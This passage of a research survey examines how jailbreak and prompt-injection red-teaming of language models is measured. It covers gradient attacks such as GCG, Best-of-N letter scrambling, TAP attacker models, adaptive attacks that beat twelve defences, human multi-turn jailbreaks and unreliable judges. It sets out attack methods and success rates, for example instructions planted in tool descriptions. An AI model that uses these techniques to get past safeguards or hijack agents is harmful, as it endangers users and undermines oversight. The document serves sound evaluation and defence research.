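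They tested the new objective on 200 HarmBench requests, with GCG and with a version of PGD that searches over blends of tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | GCG, opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
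| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's output when it starts to produce harmful content. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The paper's headline figure of 50% covers only requests for which the attack had already worked on the unprotected model, and for these the attack used that model's harmful answers as hints.

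The GCG version used the same judge to guide the search and to score the results, so it may have found answers that fool the judge. The PGD version used a different judge during the search and still improved on every model, which suggests that much of the gain is real.

Another test separated the effect of the objective from that of the gradient. On Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues filled GCG's shortlist with random swaps but used the new objective to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Gradient-based shortlists did better still, even when the gradient came from the old opening loss. The gradient therefore helped, but less than choosing the right swap from the shortlist.

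### Failures that one answer misses

Many tests, including Geisler and colleagues', evaluate a single answer per prompt. That answer is always the same, because it is generated by taking the most likely token at each step. Deployed models usually sample tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time.

Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, and the most likely answer is a refusal. A test that takes the most likely token each time will never find the failure. If the test instead samples 50 answers independently, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A tester would need 149 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

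Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on 100 HarmBench requests in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The table gives GCG's success rates, in per cent, after 250 steps with the usual opening.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after agreeing | 4 | 52 |

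Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer per prompt and less safe with 50.

Sampling 50 answers of 256 tokens adds only about 0.2% to the computation for a 250-step GCG search, because one GCG step takes about as much as generating 92 such answers. Beyer and colleagues found that splitting the same computation better between optimising and sampling raised the attack's success rate by up to 37 percentage points. In some cases, a better split matched the original attack's success rate with a hundredth of the computation.

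Optimisation still helps. On Llama 3.1, sampling 1,000 answers to each request with no suffix gave a success rate of 65%, and GCG did better with only 50 answers. But GCG worked mainly by reducing refusals. Among the answers that weren't refusals, the harmful share hardly changed during the search. A loss that rewards only agreement would be expected to produce this pattern, but the REINFORCE version showed a similar one, and Beyer and colleagues don't know why.

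The best objective can also depend on the number of answers. Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible instead of making a particular opening more likely. On Llama 3.1, it did worse than the opening loss with one answer (29% against 37%) but better with 50 (84% against 79%).

### Judges that count harmless answers

Sampling more answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers.

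In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases counted a success for every request, while a Qwen3 model that scored the content counted successes for half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so even the lower figure needs human checking.

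Looking for refusal phrases is an especially poor test. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automated judges with people's ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, overstated harmfulness by only 0.012 and had a rank correlation of 0.846. It gives refusals a score of 0 and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are:

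$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A small average error can hide larger errors on individual answers. StrongREJECT was off by 0.196 on average on answers that people rated above zero.

An answer can also look useful and be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

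$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}},$$

counting only questions that the jailbroken model tries to answer. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals on maths, but the tax was as high as 92%. PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, had one of the highest taxes, while filling the prompt with examples of a compliant model had little effect on accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks, rather than the refusal training, caused most of the loss.

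A wrong answer shows that the model failed to refuse, but it may be useless to an attacker, so whether it counts as a failure depends on what the tester wants to know.

Even StrongREJECT can be badly wrong on answers produced by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that a version of this judge had flagged as harmful. They counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even with wrong information, yet they found only 1,437 harmful answers (22%). (The paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the other way round, but it also reports that harmless ratings were the most common.) Beyer and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, so their success rates with 50 answers may be too high.

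The paper's title refers to four other judges, whose accuracy was only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The selection included only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that judges find easy, so the result doesn't mean that judges are guessing in general.

### Comparing searches with the same judge

A lenient judge can make a gradient search look better or worse than other attacks. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three models. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, for three of the attacks.

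| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers to the translation attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. GCG has a higher success rate than persuasive rewriting under two judges but about half its rate under the third. Neither result settles which search misses more failures, because the rewriting attack had five answers per request while GCG had one, and the Qwen3 model that judged the answers had also rewritten the prompts.

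A fair comparison of two searches requires the same judge for both, but it can still go wrong because the judge may make more mistakes on one search's answers. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real successes from both searches. Search A truly succeeds 40% of the time and the judge wrongly counts 2% of its failed attempts as successes, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 37%. Search B truly succeeds only 20% of the time, but its strange answers lead the judge to count 40% of its failed attempts as successes, so its measured rate is 50%, higher than Search A's.

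*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a comparison in which Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks until the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had found harmful. It then had the lowest. This correction is rough, because a request may have several flagged answers. If each of ten flagged answers has a 20% chance of being harmful, there is an 89% chance that at least one is, assuming that the judge's errors are independent.

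Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish poor measurement from comparisons of unlike quantities, such as success in one attempt and success in any of 50. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, so a fair comparison needs both the same rule for counting successes and a judge checked on each search's answers. People should label a random sample of answers from each search, including those the judge marked harmless, because checking only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not the failures the judge missed.

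## Failures outside the space being searched

A search with a sound objective and a reliable judge can still mislead a tester if the set of inputs it covers is too narrow. GCG's standard suffix has 20 tokens, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 possible suffixes. If a program could try all of them and the model refused every time, this would prove that the model is safe against 20-token suffixes, but it wouldn't show what the model does when a user rewrites the request or spreads it over a conversation.

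Suppose a model refuses every prompt that contains one particular word. If the request contains that word, so do all 10^90 prompts in the search space. Even a perfect suffix search then finds no prompt that the model answers, although a user who replaces the word with a synonym gets an answer.

An MNIST model that had learned to withstand small pixel changes still failed on almost every digit under rotations and shifts. No search over small pixel changes, however thorough, would have found those failures.

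Write S for the small set and T for a larger set that includes it. Let R_S and R_T be the shares of requests with at least one failure in each set, and R_A the share for which a search of S finds one. The shortfall then has two parts:

$$R_T - R_A = (R_T - R_S) + (R_S - R_A).$$

The first bracket is the number of requests that fail only outside S, and the second is the number with failures in S that the search missed. If 80 of 100 requests have a failure in T, 30 have one in S, and the search finds 27 of those 30, its recall is 90% in S but 34% in T. A perfect search of S would add three requests, and finding the other 50 would require searching a larger set.

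### Choosing the allowed set

Enlarging the allowed set can only raise the true failure rate, but it can lower the measured one because the same search covers a larger set more thinly. If 1% of the inputs in a set S fail for some request, 1,000 random tries are almost certain to find a failure. If only 0.05% of the inputs fail in a larger set T that contains S, 1,000 tries have a 39% chance of finding one.

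The set of allowed attacks can also be so large that a successful attack doesn't show a real failure. For example, an attacker who may paste a harmful text into the prompt can ask the model to copy it, but the output gives the attacker nothing new. A sensible set includes whatever a real attacker could do, as long as the output would still count as a failure. For a public chatbot, that includes rewording a request and replying to the model's answers.

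Even small changes to the set of attacks being searched can change the measured success rate. In an early experiment on a Qwen3-4B agent, Hofer and colleagues had GCG optimize 30 tokens around a planted instruction. The attack succeeded in about 14% of attempts with half the tokens on each side of the instruction, 8% with all of them before it and 3% with all of them after it. A tester who tried only suffixes would have reported about a fifth of the success rate possible with the same number of tokens. The experiment covered only one group of tasks, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

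### People against automated attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues compared automated attacks with multi-turn attacks by experienced human testers. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and several defended versions of Llama-3-8B. For each request, one tester had up to 30 minutes. A second started from scratch if the first only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. The testers saw only a chat window, while GCG, one of the automated attacks, had access to the model's weights.

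The table gives success rates as percentages. "Latent training" means training the model against disturbances to its internal values, and "late refusal" means training it to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

| Search | Circuit breakers | Latent training | Late refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
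| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 |

On the model with circuit breakers, people succeeded on 124 requests and GCG succeeded on 7. If the allowed set is everything a user can type, GCG's recall was at most 5.6% (7/124).

Li and colleagues warn against treating these results as a like-for-like comparison. Human testing allowed up to three attempts by different testers, who could also vary how randomly the model chose its words, while the automated attacks used default settings and sent a single message. Human testing was also orders of magnitude more expensive. The judging did not favour people, however, because a human success had to be approved by a reviewer and then by GPT-4o, which rejected 6% to 12% of those the reviewers had approved.

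Two defences also ranked differently under human attack than under automated attack. Automated attacks had a reported success rate of 0% against Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with other protections, but people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. People succeeded less often against the open model with circuit breakers, which had looked weaker under automated attack. This comparison is rough because the automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers, whose set-up may have differed.

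### Whether the conversation was necessary

About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. This could mean the failures occur only in conversations, or that conversations help people find failures that a single message could also produce.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*. They took the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had collected and condensed them into single prompts, using three fixed formats and leaving out the model's replies. The table gives success rates in per cent on four other models.

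| Model | Conversation | Single prompt, by format | Any of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |

The last column favors the single prompts, since it gives them three tries and the conversations only one. But each single-prompt format on its own also did about as well as the conversations, and sometimes better. The conversations may have been at a disadvantage, because people had written each message in reply to a different model's answers. Ha and colleagues also found that some tactics, such as building on an earlier refusal, lost effectiveness in a single prompt.

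Most of these failures therefore lie within the set of single prompts, though far outside the set of 20-token suffixes. People found them by reading the model's answers and deciding what to try next, and a search over single prompts might not have found them.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time in five-turn conversations and 35% of the time in a single turn. These two rates alone can't show whether the attack needed a conversation or just more tries, because five independent attempts with a 35% success rate would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.65^5). Five separate attempts would probably do somewhat worse than this in practice, since real requests differ in difficulty.

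*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with conversations about the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations caused more failures, even though many of their messages looked harmless on their own. The one-attempt limit means extra tries can't explain the difference, but the single prompts and the conversations were written by different programs, so part of the difference may come from how well each program writes.

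In a more controlled comparison, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five conversational attacks with the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. Equal limits and a shared judge substantially changed the ranking, and some attacks lost much of their lead. The component that wrote the messages mattered most. Zhang and colleagues then combined parts of two attacks, and the combined attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. As with the gradient attacks that AI agents redesigned, the published versions had missed failures that recombining their parts could find.

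### Ten thousand versions of a request

Best-of-N searches a different set and uses no optimisation at all. In Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the attack works as follows:

1. Make random changes to the letters of the request, such as their order and capitalisation, while keeping it readable.
2. Send the altered request to the model.
3. Have a judge check the answer.
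4. Repeat with new random changes until an answer is harmful or the attack has used its N tries.

The attack doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. With 10,000 tries on each of 159 HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 89% of them with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once with the original wording succeeded on 0.6% of requests with Claude and none with Gemini. People checked every answer that the judge flagged.

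Part of this success comes from repetition, because the models choose their words at random. Hughes and colleagues also sent the original request 500 times for comparison. With the same number of tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often, depending on the model. Altered requests still worked when the models always chose the most likely token, although the success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from searching a larger set of inputs.

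When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt another 100 times, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average. A tester who tries each altered request once will therefore miss many failures.

*Depth, Not Breadth* sets a condition for interpreting such results, which is that the N tries must really differ. The paper estimates the success rate from M stored tries, of which k succeeded. The chance that a random selection of N of them includes a success is

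$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

If 2 of 100 tries succeed, a random selection of 10 includes at least one success 19% of the time. But if the attack rewrites a request the same way every time, and neither the model nor the defence is random, all 100 tries are identical. The formula still gives a number, but that number doesn't measure what a more varied search would find.

### Forecasting from a limited set

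Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve described how success grew with the number of tries:

$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. A curve through these two points has b ≈ 0.28 and predicts 93% after a million tries.

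But the fitted curve approaches 100% for any positive a and b, even if some requests never fail. If 5% of requests never fail however the attacker rearranges their letters, the true rate can't exceed 95%. So a good fit over the first 10,000 tries doesn't show that every request has a rearrangement that causes a failure. *Escaping Alignment* also disputes the fit, reporting that success does not follow a clean power law.

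The curve gives even less information about other sets of inputs. Adding a 20-token suffix to a request and changing the request's letters produce two sets, neither of which contains the other, so even a perfect search of one could miss every failure in the other.

### A language model as the attacker

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with a search run by a language model. They used AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. In each of these four areas, they paired each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four malicious instructions, which gave 80 pairs in total. A program checked whether each attack had succeeded, so no judge had to interpret the result.

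The language-model search was TAP, in which an attacker model writes several injections, a second model scores the agent's responses, and the attacker revises the most promising injections. The table gives success rates in per cent against Qwen3-4B. A "universal" attack uses the same text for every task, and that text was developed on a separate set of 18 pairs.

| Attack | Separate text for each task | Universal text |
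|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| TAP with GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6 | 10.7 |

TAP, with GPT-5 writing the text, succeeded almost twice as often as GCG. The gradient is unlikely to explain the gap, since GCG did about as well with random proposals in the earlier ablation on the same model, but three other differences could.

One difference between GCG and TAP is the text each was allowed to use. GCG chose 30 tokens around a fixed instruction, while TAP could write hundreds of characters. TAP could also reword the instruction when it wrote a separate text for each task, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much, because universal TAP had to keep the instruction fixed and did just as well. The length and wording of the surrounding text are more likely to explain the difference in results.

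The two attackers also use different information. GCG uses the model's weights but takes no account of what the tokens it chooses mean. GPT-5 was trained on a great deal of text about how people persuade and deceive, and Hofer and colleagues also gave it a list of known injection strategies. After each attempt, it received the agent's full response, including any tool calls.

The two TAP rows used the same set and search settings and differ only in the attacker model. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini reduced the universal attack's success rate from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. The weaker attacker missed at least three quarters of the stronger one's successes. A tester who had only GPT-5-mini could have concluded that GCG was the better attack, or that the agent was fairly safe.

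Attacker models can also refuse to attack. With GPT-5-mini, about 47% of the final outputs from unsuccessful searches were refusals or empty text. Hofer and colleagues reduced that share to about 23% by changing the set-up. A model's safety training can therefore make it worse at finding safety failures in other models.

The third difference is compute, which is hard to compare. GCG made 204,800 loss checks per run. TAP generated at most 24 new texts per round for five rounds, for a total of at most 120. A run took about 1.5 hours for GCG and 0.6 hours for TAP, and the universal versions took 21.9 and 2.4 hours. But each of TAP's texts required a call to a much larger model than Qwen3-4B, and the hours don't measure how much computation those calls used.

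The result also varied between tasks. In the group of tasks covering email, calendars and files, universal GCG matched or beat TAP. Hofer and colleagues suggest that these tasks gave TAP fewer opportunities to use persuasion, but they didn't test this.

Universal TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts against GPT-5, but for 30% of the task pairs, at least one attempt worked. Suffixes and prefixes that GCG had found on smaller models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. Hofer and colleagues had no access to GPT-5's weights and never ran a gradient search on it, so the figure of less than 1% doesn't measure what such a search could find.

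### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Those rates came from tests using fixed collections of old attacks, or standard searches that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence.

The tests used two kinds of automated search that write ordinary text. In the evolutionary version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, guided by the target's responses and another model's scores, for up to 800 queries. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model gets five tries in each of 32 sessions per case, and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. The table gives the main success rates as percentages.

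| Defence | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Evolutionary | 95–99 |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| RPO | Gradient (GCG) | 96 |
| Circuit breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Evolutionary | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Evolutionary | 90–94 |
| PIGuard | Evolutionary | 71 |
| MELON | Evolutionary | 76, or 95 with knowledge of the defence |
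| Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80 |

The last figure is the target's accuracy at the attacker's task, which was about the same as with no defence. The two figures for MELON are for the same search, which did 19 points better when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

The success rate also depends on the underlying model. For defences that work with any model, the table mostly uses results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the evolutionary search succeeded on between 47% and 81% of tasks, depending on the defence, and on 75% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that more parallel runs would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

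These results show that the original tests had badly underestimated what an attacker could do, but they don't rank the methods of attack. Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one defence, RPO, where it came within two points of reinforcement learning. Hofer and colleagues say this work found gradient methods the least effective on AgentDojo, but its list of experiments includes no gradient attack on those tasks. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching over ordinary text. GCG is missing from the other rows because of that judgement, not because it was tested there and did worse.

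Researchers have tested the circuit-breaker defence against several of the searches in this section and against Geisler and colleagues' GCG variant, which uses a new objective.

| Search | What it could write | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, in Li and colleagues' test | A suffix | 2.9 |
| GCG with the REINFORCE objective | A suffix | 23 |
| People | Whole conversations | 51.7 |
| Best-of-N, 10,000 tries | The request with altered letters | 52 |
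| Reinforcement learning | Text from an attacker model | 100 |

The requests and judges differ between rows, so small gaps mean little, and the near-tie between people and Best-of-N is probably a coincidence. The second row shows that ordinary GCG missed many failures within the set of suffixes it searches. A perfect search of that set would have succeeded on at least 23% of the requests in that test, and perhaps on nearly all of them. The remaining gap could come from the small size of the set, weak search within it, or both, and the table doesn't show which.

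### What people find and miss

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare the participants with the evolutionary search, the search succeeded in 69%. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

This comparison sets a single run of the program against the combined efforts of a crowd. If each participant has a 2% chance of succeeding in a scenario, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 98% (1 − 0.98^200). A program with the same 2% chance would almost certainly fail in its only run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Participants also spread their effort unevenly, so these individual comparisons are rough.

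The crowd's perfect score therefore reflects its many varied attempts more than the skill of a typical person. In one challenge with GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded.

Human testers can draw on a large set of attacks, but they try only a small fraction of it. They are unlikely to type a 20-token string like those GCG finds, or to try 10,000 arrangements of the same letters. They also need to know the subject. Li and colleagues tested a model trained to forget hazardous biology, and they removed the 30-minute time limit because testers without a background in the field struggled to succeed within it. The testers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points on 43 questions, but their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench defences.

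In 2026, a study by the UK AI Security Institute used automated black-box search to find failures in safeguards that had withstood long human testing. Human search therefore misses some failures too.

As with AutoAttack, combining searches helps when they fail on different inputs. On the late-refusal model, the best of Li and colleagues' six automated attacks succeeded on 35.0% of requests, but at least one of the six succeeded on 68.3%. On the model with circuit breakers, the same six together succeeded on only 8.3%. The six included two gradient attacks and three that used language models to write or vary prompts, yet they missed most of the requests where people succeeded.

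## What a failed attack says about a model

A tester who finds no failure and concludes that the model has none is relying on four premises:

1. The allowed set covers the inputs that matter.
2. The search would probably find a failure if the set contained one.
3. The search's objective leads towards the failure, and the judge recognises it.
4. The budget was large enough.

Together, these assumptions make the conclusion probable but not certain. If any of them is badly wrong, the search would probably have found nothing even on a vulnerable model, so its failure is weak evidence for the conclusion.

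### Objections to the four premises

An attacker can use inputs that the tester never considered. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 language-model agents tasks from AgentDojo. They planted the same malicious instruction, word for word, in either a tool's output or the tool's description. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the instruction in 8.8% of cases when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. A tester who tried only tool outputs would have thought the model fairly safe.

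No list of inputs is complete, so the best reply is to make a narrower claim. "The search found no failure in tool outputs" stays true whatever else an attacker could do, and it may be enough for a system that accepts no untrusted tool descriptions. Earlier results can also help in choosing where else to search. In 76.9% of Sakib and colleagues' comparisons, the location that was riskier for a model on three groups of tasks was also riskier on the fourth.

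Showing that the search would probably find a failure is harder, because unknown failures may be harder to find than the known ones used to measure recall. A test on known failures can still show that a search is poor, if it is run on the model in question. HotFlip's recall for typos was 62% on an ordinary text classifier but 8% on one trained against it.

The scoring can also count a successful search as a failure. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge matched phrases, changing only the length of the model's answers could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Labelling a sample of answers by hand would expose the judge's errors but not a bad search objective, because a search with a bad objective may produce no harmful answers.

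A failed attack doesn't rule out success with a larger budget. Best-of-N was still succeeding on new requests after thousands of tries. The attacker's tools also matter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences for language models, reports that replacing the assistant model in one attack raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%. Testers can report success rates at several budgets, up to the largest that a likely attacker could use. A success rate that has stopped rising isn't enough to show robustness, because a search stuck at a poor local optimum also stops improving.

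### How much a failed search should lower the odds

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the allowed set contains a failure. Let r be the search's recall, here the probability that it finds a failure if there is one. A model with no failures always gives an empty result, provided that someone checks the successes. A model with a failure gives one with probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a failure exists after the search has found nothing:

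$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)}.$$

ARCA found 11.1% of the known solutions in GPT-2 when it had the same number of tokens as the brute-force search. If we start with a 50% chance that a failure exists, an empty result from a search with that recall lowers the chance to 47% (0.4445/0.9445). With 90% recall, an empty result would lower it to 9%.

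| Probability before the search | After, with 11.1% recall | After, with 50% recall | After, with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

The probability that a defence can be broken after an attack fails depends as much on the starting probability as on the search. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against all 12 defences they tried, so 90% may be a fairer starting point than 50% for a new defence of the same kind. From that starting point, a failed search with 90% recall still leaves a probability of about 47% that the defence can be broken.

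The calculation holds only if the other three premises are true and recall on known failures carries over to the model being tested, which is doubtful for a figure from GPT-2. Suppose instead that each of four conditions has a 90% chance of being met: the allowed set includes the failure, the search can reach it, the budget is large enough and the judge recognises it. The chance of finding the failure is then 0.9⁴, or 66%, and an empty result lowers the probability that the failure exists from 50% to only 26%.

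A second search helps only if it would find failures that the first one missed. If two independent searches with 90% recall both find nothing, the probability that the model has a failure drops from 50% to 1%. If both searches miss the same tenth of failures, the probability stays at 9%, where it was after the first search.

The same issue arises when a tester runs one search on many requests. Suppose half of 100 requests have a failure. If the misses are independent, a search with 11.1% recall would miss all 50 with probability 0.889^50, or about 0.3%, so even a weak search could provide strong evidence against failures this common. But if the recall is low because the search works on a few models and is useless on the rest, 100 empty results are hardly more informative than one.

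### Whether the choice of search changes the ranking

A search that misses many failures could still rank models correctly if it missed a similar share on each. HarmBench was an early large test of this in 2024, with 18 attacks and 33 models. One model, R2D2, was trained on suffixes that GCG kept updating during training. The table compares the success rates of attacks on R2D2, in per cent, with those on Llama 2 and on Zephyr, the most similar model without this training.

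| Search | Llama 2 7B | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32.5 | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| PAIR | 9.3 | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 9.3 | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 0.8 | 66.0 | 13.6 |

R2D2 failed about a sixth as often as Llama 2 under GCG, but more than six times as often under TAP. R2D2's training reduced GCG's success rate by 64 points compared with Zephyr, but TAP's by only about 6. GCG even succeeded less often on R2D2 than plain requests with no attack, which succeeded 14.2% of the time.

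Even an average over many attacks depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. HarmBench's main results for text include seven attacks that optimise tokens with gradients or reuse suffixes found that way. Their average success rate is 2.7% on R2D2 and 13.8% on Llama 2 7B. The other nine, which include plain requests, average 31.4% on R2D2 and 4.2% on Llama 2 7B. A benchmark made up mostly of gradient attacks would have ranked R2D2 as the safer model.

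Other rankings were stable. Llama 2 7B had a lower success rate than Vicuna 7B under every one of these 16 attacks. The reversal involved a model that had been trained against one of the searches.

Sakib and colleagues found reversals without any such training. Moving the same instruction from tool outputs to tool descriptions reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. Two unrelated rankings would order about 39 pairs differently, so a model's rank on one test barely predicted its rank on the other. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through tool outputs and 6.8% through tool descriptions, the opposite pattern from Gemini-3-Flash.

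Most models didn't have a large hidden weakness, however. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's success rate for outputs with the higher of its two rates. The median difference was 1.4 points, but two models with large differences raised the mean to 9.1. Ranking the models by the higher rate instead of the output rate reversed the order of 15 pairs.

The location of the instruction also affected how well the defences worked. Repeating the user's request, or marking untrusted text, worked much better against instructions in tool outputs than against those in descriptions. A filter that read the descriptions worked against both. These experiments used a fixed instruction with no search, so the differences come from the choice of inputs rather than the quality of a search. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions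 people draw about which system is safer.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

A tester can also ask how likely a failure is on inputs from a particular source, instead of whether any input causes one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small language models with one, two or four layers. They generated random text of a fixed kind, such as Spanish tokens, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion samples per model and kind of text to choose tokens whose true frequency was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

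Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having done so. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original source and q(x) in the altered one, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the input fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a failing input has a probability of one in a million in the original source and one in ten in the altered one. Among 1,000 draws, about 100 will fail. Each counts as 0.00001 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

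One version uses gradients to choose token swaps, a technique taken from GCG. Like GCG, it has to find failing inputs, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero. The estimate therefore depends, as an ordinary red-teaming result does, on the search being able to find failing inputs when they exist.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can estimate the probability of a failure without finding a failing input. It records the model's internal values just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counts how many combinations would produce the rare token. With 65,000 samples, there are over four billion combinations. If a failure needs an unusual first part and an unusual second part, and each occurs once in 10,000 samples, the two would almost certainly never occur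 together in 65,000 samples. But each would appear about 6.5 times, giving about 42 failing combinations and an estimated probability of one in 100 million.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss

$$D(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which penalises underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, and both beat ordinary sampling. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who doesn't know the truth couldn't do this, and the adjustment may have favoured methods that often return zero.

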